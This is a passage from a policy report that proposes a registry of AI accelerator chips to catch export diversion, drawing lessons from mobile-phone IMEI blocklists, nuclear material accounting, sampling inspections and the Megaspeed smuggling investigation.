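4. Add the seven digits that were not doubled: 3 + 9 + 8 + 0 + 0 + 7 + 1 = 28. The total is 53.
5. The next multiple of ten is 60, so the check digit is 7.

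The full IMEI is 359182060473157. If a clerk typed the last serial digit as 6 instead of 5, the total would be 55 and the check digit would have to be 5 rather than 7, so the computer would reject the entry. A forger can calculate a valid check digit, so it offers no protection against fakes. The phone does not send the check digit when a network checks the number.

An IMEI is much like a GPU's UUID. It is supposed to be unique, and software can read it remotely, but the network has no independent way to check the IMEI a phone reports.

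### How a network refuses a phone

On a 5G network the check works as follows:

1. The phone gives its IMEI when it first registers with the network, according to 3GPP's *Services offered by the 5G-EIR NF*.
2. The network can send the number to the operator's equipment identity register, a database of device numbers.
3. The register looks for the number on its lists and replies.
4. The network refuses the phone, or cuts off a call in progress, if the phone is on the prohibited list or missing from the allowed list.

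3GPP's *Use of the equipment identity register* also defines a tracked list. Phones on it keep working while the network records their use. Tracking a diverted accelerator would be better than blocking it, because its replies are useful to investigators.

The standards require none of this. Operators decide whether to use the lists, and ETSI's *5G System; Equipment Identity Register Services* (2026) describes the whole register as an optional part of the network.

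A thief could get round one operator's list by inserting another operator's SIM card, so operators share their lists through the GSMA. Insurers, phone makers, resellers and inventory managers can add entries too. Only operators that have committed to checking and blocking phones can download the list. Others, such as police forces and second-hand dealers, can use a separate service to check a phone's status. A chip registry would need much the same split between bulk access and single lookups.

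Each entry has a reason code, such as stolen or lost, faulty, fraudulently obtained, or blocked by court order. Only the company that added an entry can remove it, and generally only with the matching code, such as "found" for a "stolen" entry. This is more careful than a certificate list that marks entries only as "revoked".

Operators can choose which entries to download, partly because laws differ between countries. The GSMA expects operators to use the fraud code only if operators in their country have agreed on what counts as fraud, and it does not expect operators in other countries to act on it. A chip blocklist would raise the same problem, because reselling an H200 to a Chinese company may break American export rules without breaking any law in the country where the sale takes place.

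Some countries run a central register that exchanges data with the GSMA for all their operators. The GSMA asks why the operators can't connect directly, and requires a separate identity number for each operator so that it is clear who reported what.

### Blocklists and allowlists

A blocklist refuses only the devices on it, while an allowlist accepts only the devices on it. If a device is left off the list by mistake, a blocklist wrongly accepts it and an allowlist wrongly refuses it.

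| Phone | With a blocklist | With an allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen and reported | Refused | Accepted until somebody removes it from the list |
| Smuggled in to avoid tax | Accepted | Refused |
| Has an invented IMEI | Accepted | Refused, unless the number happens to be on the list |
| Has an IMEI copied from a lawful phone | Accepted | Accepted |
| Lawful, but the owner never registered it | Accepted | Refused |

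The GSMA also maintains an allowlist of authorised type allocation codes, which identify phone models rather than individual phones. A network that uses the list can refuse a phone with a made-up code, but a forger can copy the code of a real model.

A blocklist takes less work to maintain than an allowlist because someone has to act only when a device goes missing. An allowlist needs an entry for every lawful device, and each missing entry cuts off an innocent user. For accelerators, a list of diverted chips would be a blocklist, and a full registry could serve as an allowlist.

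### Britain: a good blocklist and an export trade

In 2002, Britain made it a crime to change a phone's IMEI without the manufacturer's consent, punishable by up to five years in prison. British mobile operators also block stolen phones, and thieves have responded by selling them abroad.

Darren Scates of London's Metropolitan Police told a parliamentary committee that people had reported about 80,000 smartphones stolen in the city in 2024, up from 64,000 in 2023 (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). The police had given Apple and Google the IMEIs of about 4,000 stolen phones and asked where they had reconnected. Scates concluded that about three-quarters of stolen phones go abroad, with about 28 percent going to Algeria and about 28 percent to China (including Hong Kong). In October 2025 the police alleged that a single network had sent up to 40,000 stolen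 phones from Britain to China in a year (Tahir, *Phone giants under pressure to 'design out' thefts*, 2025).

Scates thought that blocking works fairly well in Britain and probably explains why most stolen phones leave the country. Blocking is incomplete even there, because some phones have several IMEIs and the operator may block only one. Stolen phones still sell on the street for £300 to £400, just under a third of what he said they cost new.

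The GSMA's list reaches only operators that join. Scates put its coverage at about 10 percent of the world's operators, with poor coverage in most of Africa, the Middle East and the Far East. GSMA (2024) gave a higher figure, 130 of about 800 operators. Li's 2019 slides for the association put the number at more than 120, so membership had hardly grown in five years. These figures don't measure the share of the world's phone users covered, since some operators are far larger than others.

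The police have therefore been asking Apple and Google since October 2023 to refuse cloud services to phones reported stolen, a block that would work in any country. By June 2025 the companies had not agreed. They worried, among other things, that people would abuse the block, for example by reporting a partner's phone as stolen. Scates replied that Vodafone saw no significant abuse of network blocking and could reverse mistakes.

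The companies also claimed that thieves sell the phones mainly for parts, which a cloud block would not prevent. The Independent reported that MPs doubted this because police figures showed that 78 percent of stolen devices later reconnected. When the committee complained to the Home Secretary in October 2025, Google responded that it had invested in advanced theft protection, according to the BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs*.

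### India, Pakistan and Kenya

India runs a central blocklist for all its mobile operators. According to the Government of India, the owner of a stolen phone reports it to the police, gets a replacement SIM card, and then asks for the phone to be blocked, submitting a copy of the police report and proof of identity. Deccan Herald reports that the system also issues an alert with the SIM card's details when somebody puts a card into a blocked phone, which helps the police find the phone. By late 2025 India's telecoms department said it had blocked more than 4.2 million phones and traced about 2.6 million of them, though the police had recovered only about 700,000.

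Pakistan uses an allowlist, mainly to collect import tax. Under a system that its telecoms regulator introduced in 2018 and 2019, a phone brought in from abroad works for 60 days, after which the networks stop serving it unless the owner has registered it and paid any tax due. The scheme appears to have shifted supply from imports to local factories, though a 2020 policy that favoured local assembly explains some of the change. By the regulator's count, local factories made about 25 million phones in 2021, up from about 5 million in 2018, while commercial imports fell from about 17 million to about 10 million.

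From 1 January 2025, Kenyan authorities required importers to list the IMEI of every phone in their customs papers, and local assemblers to report the IMEIs of the phones they made. Mobile operators were to check new phones against a list of tax-paid devices. Phones already in use by the end of October 2024 were exempt, so the government did not have to register tens of millions of old devices. In July 2025 Kenya's High Court held the scheme unconstitutional after a rights group challenged it on privacy grounds.

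The court's objection would be weaker for accelerators in a company's data centre. Kenya's customs rule is a useful model for Malaysia, which has no list of its chip importers. If importers had to put the serial number of every server on the import form, customs would at least have a list of what had arrived.

### One number on 13,557 phones

In June 2020 police in Meerut, in northern India, said that about 13,500 phones around the country were using the same IMEI, according to Udayavani's *Over 13,000 mobile phones found running on same IMEI, manufacturer booked* (2020). Commsrisk's *Indian Police Find Same IMEI Used by 13,557 Handsets from Chinese Manufacturer* names the maker as Vivo. The police discovered the shared IMEI after an officer's phone kept malfunctioning following a repair and he gave it to the force's cyber-crime staff. The police opened a fraud case against Vivo and its service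 centre.

The police blamed the manufacturer, but many phones can end up with the same IMEI in other ways. A repair shop might load the same software image, IMEI included, onto every replacement circuit board. Counterfeiters might copy a number they know networks accept. A thief might copy one to get a blocked phone working again. Changing an accelerator's ECID takes a laboratory, whereas one dealer told Deccan Herald that changing an IMEI costs between 400 rupees for a cheap phone and 3,000 for an iPhone, although it is less common than it used to be.

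The GSMA's registry would not have detected the Meerut phones on its own, because it lists phones that somebody has reported, not phones in use. The registry marks a number as a suspected duplicate if two companies report it, and as a known duplicate once a company reports that the number has been copied into several phones.

An operator can see more, since each connection includes the IMEI and the identity of the SIM card. Three SIM cards used with one IMEI in a month may belong to one person who travels a lot, but thousands in the same hour would show that more than one phone has that IMEI. Simultaneous calls from Meerut and Mumbai would show this even if only two phones shared the IMEI.

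Finding a duplicate IMEI doesn't show which phone is the original, because all the phones send the same 14 digits. If a thief steals one of the 13,557, the operators must either leave it working or block its IMEI and cut off 13,556 other people. Most of those people presumably bought their phones honestly.

Oracle's *EIR List Determination*, from a manual for register software, describes a way to block a shared IMEI without cutting off every subscriber who uses it. When the register finds an IMEI on its blocklist, it can also look up the subscriber's identity and let the phone connect if that subscriber has an exemption. The operators could exempt the other 13,556 subscribers and refuse everyone else who uses the number. However, an honest owner who changes SIM cards would lose service until the operator updates the exemption.

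Accelerators with device keys don't need this workaround, because a copied number is not enough to answer a challenge.

The harder problem is getting both GPUs to report. The Meerut phones all sent their IMEI because their users wanted to make calls, but the buyer of a smuggled GPU has no similar reason to report its identity. A search for duplicates would find factory errors, sloppy repairs and some smuggled chips that later go on sale in the legal market, but it would miss a smuggled chip that stays in Shenzhen.

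### Whether the comparison holds for accelerators

A phone blocklist depends above all on the phone needing a network that can refuse it. Accelerators can run offline, so a blocked one loses nothing its owner needs. A blocked phone loses calls and mobile data, but according to GSMA's *Mobile devices*, the block has no effect on Wi-Fi.

Repair centres, cloud customers and lenders could still refuse a blocklisted accelerator, which would lower its resale value outside China. The lower resale value would matter much less to a buyer who wants to use the chip until it wears out.

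Apple and Google can act against a stolen phone in any country by refusing it services its user wants. Nvidia has no equivalent hold on most of its chips. The phone technology closest to what Nvidia would need is a remote lock. Dion Price, who runs the phone-locking company Trustonic, told MPs that his system takes in IMEIs from shipping lists before the phones reach a shop, and can then lock any of them within 30 seconds. Price has a commercial interest in the system, but he acknowledged that a phone needs a signal and that the system has to capture it when somebody first turns it on, so it can't protect phones already in use.

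Thieves in London wrap stolen phones in foil to block the signal, and a smuggler could similarly keep an accelerator off the internet. Expiring licences would avoid this weakness, but only on new chips.

Phone blocklists rely on owners reporting thefts, which they usually do within hours because they want the phone back. A smuggled accelerator has usually been sold to a willing buyer, so neither the buyer nor the seller has a reason to report it. Blocklist entries would have to come from investigators, or from a rule that treats a chip as missing when its owner fails to confirm possession on time.

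A blocklist works best if other countries join, but phone blocking is weakest in the places where stolen phones go. The main destination for smuggled accelerators is China, which is unlikely to enforce an American list of chips that its own companies are using. The GSMA says its phone blocklist will deter theft globally only if regulation lets all countries share data, and after years of effort about five in six operators still do not take part. A presentation on the website of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, argues that blocking counterfeit phones in consumers' hands leaves fraudsters free to sell elsewhere, so governments should concentrate on the source. That advice fits accelerators better than phones, because nearly all accelerators pass through a few factories and server makers, while a thief can take a phone from anyone on the street.

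There are more than eight billion mobile connections worldwide, according to Li's slides. A registry of ten million accelerators would be about 800 times smaller, so the size of the database should not be a problem. The smaller number also allows checks that would be impractical for phones, such as sending an inspector to read the identifiers in a data centre. But one accelerator can cost as much as 30 new phones, so a forger can justify putting much more effort into faking its identity.

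Of these schemes, an import allowlist like Pakistan's is the most worth copying for accelerators, but someone would have to block unlisted devices, as mobile networks do for phones. In Malaysia, the companies that rent out data-centre space could do this. The government could forbid them to connect a server to power unless its GPUs were on the import list. A smuggler could still ship the crates abroad unopened, but customs would then have a list of servers that had arrived and never been switched on.

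## Matching the registry to production, sales, exports and physical counts

Reconciliation means comparing the registry with the chips themselves and with records that other people keep for their own purposes, then explaining any differences. Without it, the registry gradually becomes a record of what companies once chose to report. For example, a list of servers that reached Malaysia and never drew power would help an official only if they compared it with such records or with a physical count.

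### The chip balance

The basic test is a subtraction. For one model, over a period that starts with nothing in stock:

chips made − chips scrapped − chips in stock − chips sold = 0

The vendor adds any stock it held at the start of the period to the chips made, then subtracts recorded sales and the chips still in stock. A positive result means some chips left without a recorded sale. A negative result means somebody counted chips twice or the factory made more than it declared.

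No company knows all of these numbers directly. The foundry knows how many wafers it started, but this gives only an upper limit on the number of good chips, which depends on the yield, the share of dies that work. If a foundry starts 8,000 wafers with 60 dies each, an outsider whose yield estimate is off by five percentage points will be off by 24,000 chips. The packaging plant's output is a better starting number, and inspectors could check it against the parts the plant uses. If each package needs eight memory stacks, 300,000 packages need 2.4 million stacks, and the memory makers have their own records of those sales.

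The vendor's invoices show how many chips it sold and to whom, but the government's export data are much less detailed. An American exporter's electronic filing gives the commodity code, quantity, value and recipient, and for controlled goods the export classification and any licence. It has no general field for serial numbers. Exporters of used vehicles must give each vehicle's identification number, which lets customs officers look for stolen cars, so there is a precedent for adding a similar field for accelerators.

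Many accelerators never appear in American filings. When Gigabyte builds a server in Taiwan and ships it to Malaysia, nothing leaves an American port, and the only official records are Taiwan's export declaration and Malaysia's import declaration. Comparing the two could expose a shipment whose description changed on the way. Official records reveal little smuggling when the sender lies on both declarations. In September, C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or perhaps 450 chips at $30,000 each. The high estimate of smuggling over two of those years is a thousand times larger.

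The vendor's balance also ends at its first sale. If Nvidia lawfully sells 1,000 GPUs to a Malaysian company that sends them on to Shenzhen, Nvidia's balance is still zero. Each later owner therefore needs a balance of its own:

chips received − chips resold − chips returned − chips scrapped − chips on site = 0

Governments struggle to draw up this second balance because the records are in different countries. In March 2025 Singapore was investigating servers that had gone on to Malaysia, and had asked Malaysia and the United States for help. Its minister K. Shanmugam said "we do not know for certain at this point" whether the servers had stayed there, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). In November 2026 Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the American authorities had provided little about one supplier, Supermicro, despite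 repeated requests since September 2025, The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?* reports. Supermicro says it has engaged with every request from Singapore.

### Why honest records disagree

Sales by country are a common source of false alarms. In April 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives asked Nvidia to explain why Singapore's share of its business had grown from 5 percent to 18 percent after the export controls began. Nvidia replied that its Singapore revenue "indicates the billing address", often that of an American customer's subsidiary, and that the goods went elsewhere, including to the United States and Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China* reports that the committee also asked for a list of every customer in China and Southeast Asia that had acquired more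 than 499 AI GPUs since 2020, with dates, quantities and stated final destinations. Investigators could use such a list to test Nvidia's explanation, which they cannot do with the revenue figures alone.

Contracts are an even less direct measure of hardware. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* describes documents in which Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities are investigating over possible smuggling, recorded a $2.12 billion refundable deposit for 615 systems and a $1.52 billion order for another 440. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, so a "system" is probably a whole rack. At 72 GPUs per rack, the two entries would cover about 76,000 GPUs. But both entries amended an agreement to supply computing power, under which the customer rents the hardware and never receives it. The documents do not show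 that anybody shipped these systems to China. Counting them as chip sales would create a false shortage when sales are compared with physical counts.

Timing also causes gaps between sales and import records. The Rakyat Post reported that after the November 2026 rule took effect, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Nvidia may already have counted the GPUs in those servers as sold, though the customers have not received them. If so, a comparison of Nvidia's autumn sales with the four countries' imports would show a shortfall equal to the GPUs still in the server makers' warehouses.

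The following example uses invented figures throughout. A vendor launches a new model in January, and its books on 31 December look like this:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Packages made | 300,000 |
| Scrapped | −2,000 |
| In stock | −36,930 |
| Sold | −260,000 |
| Unexplained | 1,070 |

An auditor goes through the paperwork and finds most of the missing chips:

| What happened | Effect on the balance |
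|---|---|
| 900 chips left for a server maker on 30 December, and the invoice has a January date | +900 |
| The vendor sent customers 480 replacement modules under warranty, without invoices | +480 |
| Customers returned 430 failed modules, which are in stock but still in the sales total | −430 |
| The vendor lent a customer a sample rack of 72 | +72 |
| A clerk entered six eight-GPU boards as six chips | +42 |
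| The auditor found no explanation | +6 |

Returned modules hide part of the problem in the totals, because 430 returns cancel 430 replacements and leave a difference of 50, which seems negligible beside 300,000. Customers reported those 50 modules as broken but never sent them back, so they deserve more attention than the 900 that left on 30 December.

Totals can balance by accident when one clerk's double entry makes up for another clerk's omission. A registry with identifiers avoids this problem because the auditor compares the list of chips made with the lists of chips scrapped, stocked and sold. The 430 returned modules appear on two lists and the 480 replacements appear on none, so the auditor sees 910 separate errors and knows which chip each one concerns.

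### Half a percent of five million

Suppose that vendors sell 5 million accelerators a year and that 0.5 percent of the registry's entries are wrong. That would be a good result for a database that relies on hundreds of companies to enter data by hand, but it would still leave 25,000 chips unexplained every year. Those chips would be worth $750 million at $30,000 each, and there would be three times as many of them as reportedly reached Russia through the Indian pharmaceutical company.

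Nuclear inspectors have a name for such a remainder, "material unaccounted for", or MUF. For one plant over one period:

MUF = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

In a plant that dissolves spent fuel to recover plutonium, material unaccounted for (MUF) is almost never zero, because the plutonium is in liquids that nobody can measure perfectly and some of it sticks to the pipes. In February 2005 it emerged that the accounts for Sellafield in Britain showed about 30 kilograms of plutonium missing, enough for several bombs. The operator said the figure was a matter of accounting and that no material had left the site. Inspectors check whether the MUF is larger than measurement error could explain.

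Chip registries should not copy that tolerance, because accelerators are more like sealed fuel assemblies, which inspectors count one by one. For those assemblies, inspectors expect a MUF of exactly zero and treat anything else as a mistake that somebody has to find. Each of the 25,000 chips has a known identifier and a last reported owner who can be asked about it. At half an hour each, clearing them all would take 12,500 hours, roughly a year's work for seven people.

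The pattern of the errors also helps distinguish diversion from honest mistakes. Diversion only makes chips disappear, while honest mistakes also leave some owners with chips that the registry places elsewhere. Honest mistakes are also scattered. If 500 companies share the 25,000 errors evenly, each has 50, so a company with 5,000 stands out. A smuggler who took 50 chips a year from each of many companies would be much harder to notice, but would need many companies' cooperation.

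### Checking a random sample

Comparing records shows only whether they agree with each other, so at some point someone has to inspect the chips themselves. Checking every chip is often too slow. If reading each identifier through the test pins takes half an hour, ten inspectors would need about three months to check a site with 10,000 chips.

Random sampling cuts the work. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 chips are missing. The inspector picks an identifier at random from the registry's list and asks to see that chip, which has a 99 percent chance of being there. The chance that two chips in a row are there is about 0.99 × 0.99, and so on. The inspector needs enough picks to push the chance of finding every one of them below 5 percent. The exact probability, when the inspector never picks the same chip twice, is

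P(nothing missing in the sample) = C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

where N is the number of chips on the list, m the number missing, n the number checked, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b things from a. A close approximation for the sample size is

n ≈ (1 − 0.05^(1/m)) × (N − (m − 1)/2)

For 100 missing chips this gives 0.02951 × 9,950.5, or 294 checks.

| Missing from 10,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
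|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | 2,588 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

The sample size depends almost entirely on the share of chips that are missing. If 1% are missing, a site with 100,000 chips needs 298 checks and a site with 10,000 needs 294. Sampling is therefore very good at catching an operator that has sold a large part of its stock, but nearly useless against one that has sold only ten chips.

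Inspectors therefore have to decide in advance how many missing chips would matter. The International Atomic Energy Agency calculates its samples from "significant quantities", such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly what a state would need for its first bomb. There is no agreed figure for accelerators. Export investigators might care about 100, since that many smuggled chips would be worth a few million dollars.

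Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a three-part scheme for verifying treaty limits on training large AI models. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, developers would keep enough records to show inspectors which training run a snapshot came from, and governments would monitor the supply chain so that nobody could amass chips outside the system. Inspectors would examine the snapshots on a random sample of chips. The sample can be small because a forbidden training run has to use many chips at once. If a run used 1,000 of a site's 10,000 chips, a random sample of 29 would probably include at least one of them.

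Unlike a registry of identities, Shavit's scheme needs chips that keep such snapshots. But both rely on a complete list of chips, so Shavit combines inspections with monitoring of the supply chain.

### How an inspection could go wrong

An operator with a day's notice could find out which identifiers the inspector wanted and fetch those chips from wherever they were. The inspector should choose the sample only after arriving, and the operator should not move any hardware until the visit is over.

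The inspector can then ask each chosen chip to sign a new challenge, which makes a swapped label or a copied serial number useless. Disconnecting the servers from outside networks while they answer is safest, because the operator then cannot forward the challenge to a chip elsewhere. A cloud company would object to interrupting its customers, but disconnecting one row of racks at a time might take only minutes.

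Signing is also fast enough to make sampling unnecessary for chips that are running. The inspector could challenge all 10,000 and do the slow physical checks only on the ones that failed, plus a few that passed. At 72 chips per rack, the site has about 139 racks, and a random sample of 294 chips would include chips from about 122 of them anyway.

Chips still in their crates cannot sign anything, so the inspector has to choose crates at random, have them opened and start the machines. Suppose a warehouse is supposed to hold 833 crated racks, or about 60,000 GPUs, and a tenth of the crates are empty or full of something else. Opening 29 crates at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding a bad one. If the operator chooses the 29, the inspector learns only that the operator has 29 good crates.

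The hardest part may be deciding what a mismatch means. If 0.5 percent of entries are wrong for innocent reasons, a site with 10,000 chips has about 50 wrong entries, and a test that sampled 294 chips and allowed no mismatches would fail 77 percent of honest sites. The inspector could give the operator a week to produce each missing chip or document where it went, and widen the sample if the operator can't. Better records would also make the test more useful, since with an error rate of 0.05 percent, only 14 percent of honest sites would have a mismatch in the sample.

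Smaller, more frequent visits would deter better than one large visit. If 100 chips are missing, a sample of 100 has a 64 percent chance of including at least one of them. Three visits, each with a new sample, raise that chance to 95 percent if the chips stay missing, and the operator has to worry about three inspections.

### What anyone counted at Megaspeed

Megaspeed shows that a company can go through many checks without anybody accounting for all its chips. Customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia show that it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, or 136,000 GPUs, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. The site is obscure, but its account is consistent with Bloomberg's investigation, which, as Epoch AI describes it, found tens of thousands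 fewer chips in Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres than the company had imported.

More than half of the hardware was Blackwell. If that share is of GPUs, not dollars, Megaspeed should have had at least 68,000 Blackwell GPUs, although there would be fewer packages if the customs data counted dies. Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand when they visited its data centres. An Nvidia official said that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but declined to say whether the number in storage matched the number missing from the data centres, which was the information needed to account for all the GPUs.

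Power capacity gives outsiders a rough check on how many chips a company can run. Bloomberg's investigation also found a gap between the data-centre capacity that Megaspeed declared and the hardware it imported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. In April 2026 Megaspeed's Malaysian landlord ended its contract and gave 68.4 megawatts to another cloud company. That is enough power for about 34,000 Blackwell packages, at around 2 kilowatts each including their share of the servers and cooling. The gap proves nothing by itself, because Megaspeed may have had power elsewhere and chips can be in storage for good reasons. But any chips in the building had to move when the contract ended, and a registry would have required a new address for each one.

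Jensen Huang said on 29 October 2026 that Nvidia had "studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ties to company under spying probe*. The claim may be true and still leave out most of the chips, because GPUs still in crates have not been deployed. Counting the GPUs an owner shows is also different from comparing that count with the number the owner bought, and Nvidia has published neither result.

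An American official from BIS visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in September 2024 and found Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic retelling of a New York Times report. Officials worried that somebody might ship the boxes elsewhere after the inspection, and suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no firm evidence. To learn whether the boxes stayed there, the officials would have needed to record the serial numbers and come back to check them.

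In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out a check at the company and interviewed its chief executive, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), a lawyers' summary of a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Together, the sales records and the check could have shown what Megaspeed bought and what it still had. However, *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, places the visit in Singapore, while the customs records concern chips in Malaysia and Indonesia. The departments have not published any count.

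Nvidia also put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but the joint statement gives no reason. Five months later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion". He described to the Senate an impression that Megaspeed did not want every box inspected. This is weaker evidence than a recorded refusal and does not show that any chip was missing, but it does mean that, by his account, Nvidia's inspection was incomplete. At the hearing he also said that he could not recall when he had learned of the listing and had heard the circumstances behind it only that week, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

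The listing may not have stopped Megaspeed from getting chips. The customs records include another batch of Blackwells in about November 2025, though Nvidia could have sold those chips to somebody else before June. RedState reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said Megaspeed kept buying after the listing and asked whether the listing covered its subsidiaries Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. If a registry linked each owner to its parent company, a sale to Speedmatrix would count as a sale to Megaspeed, and the registry would show whether Megaspeed bought the chips after the listing.

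On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it was adding Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies to the Entity List, a blacklist of firms that need a licence to buy American technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. To make that judgment, BIS did not need to show that any particular chip had been diverted. BIS will normally refuse licences for companies on the list, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains. The listing restricts future purchases but does not help locate the chips Megaspeed already has.

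Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has said since December 2025 that inspections and reviews by American and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has also said there is no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware left the country, although his trade ministry was still examining whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any. As of late November the Justice Department had announced no charges against the company. None of this is very reassuring, because each of the known checks covered only some of the chips and would have found no evidence of diversion even if some had taken place.

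At the hearing Elizabeth Warren went further than the evidence when she said that Huang must have counted "with his eyes closed", because Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in Shanghai. The company that pledged the Shanghai rack says it is a service provider to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted the hardware, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*. If Nvidia recorded serial numbers when it counted Megaspeed's GPUs, somebody could compare them with the serial numbers of the 72 GPUs that Gigabyte installed in the rack. A match would show that Megaspeed had the rack's GPUs on the day of the count. If none matched, Nvidia's count would be no evidence against Megaspeed in this case.

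### Chips sold before the registry began

Any registry would start with millions of chips already in use, since the four largest cloud companies alone bought 1.3 million Hopper GPUs in 2024. Registering them requires an opening inventory, a count of every chip that exists on a chosen date. Megaspeed has begun a similar count of its own GPUs. On 12 November it said it had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census", but it did not say how many GPUs it owned or which models.

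Outsiders could rely on a census by a law firm that Megaspeed pays only if it met a few conditions. The census should list every chip's identifier, because a total can include borrowed chips. The law firm would need to open the crates and compare the list with Nvidia's records of sales to Megaspeed and its subsidiaries through any channel. An inspector whom Megaspeed did not hire should then check a random sample.

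A worldwide opening inventory would work the same way on a larger scale:

1. The custodian announces a date, and the vendors give it the identifiers of every accelerator they have sold.
2. Owners declare which chips they hold on that date, and where.
3. Running chips with device keys sign a challenge. For older or switched-off chips, the owner reads out the number or photographs the label, and the registry marks the entry as unproven.
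4. Inspectors visit a random sample of sites, with more visits to those that have many unproven entries.
5. The custodian compares the declarations with the vendors' lists and asks the last known buyer about each chip that nobody declared.

The gap after the fifth step would be large and hard to interpret. In another invented example, vendors have sold 3 million chips, which are two years old on average, and owners declare 2.7 million. Some of the 300,000 undeclared chips will have failed and gone to a recycler without anyone recording their identifiers. If 2 percent of chips fail for good each year, that explains 120,000. If the true rate is between 1 and 3 percent, it explains 60,000 to 180,000, leaving 120,000 to 240,000 that somebody lost, forgot or smuggled. The inventory would give investigators 300,000 identifiers to look for, but the total would not be a reliable estimate of smuggling.

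Owners would also need a reason to declare. The lawful owner of a second-hand server may have no invoice and may fear that declaring the server will bring an investigation. A short amnesty for missing paperwork would encourage such owners to declare, but it would also let some diverted chips acquire a clean record. The custodian could limit this by offering the amnesty only in countries where the owner could lawfully have bought the chip, and by recording that the chip's earlier history is unknown.

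Kenya's phone scheme exempted every device already in use. A similar exemption for accelerators would let smugglers claim that any unregistered chip was an old one. Production records could help disprove false claims, because a die's burned-in number can be traced to its wafer and so to its date of manufacture. Any chip made after the registry's starting date should have an entry from the factory. Exempt chips would matter less as newer models replaced them, but for the first few years they would make up most of the world's accelerators.
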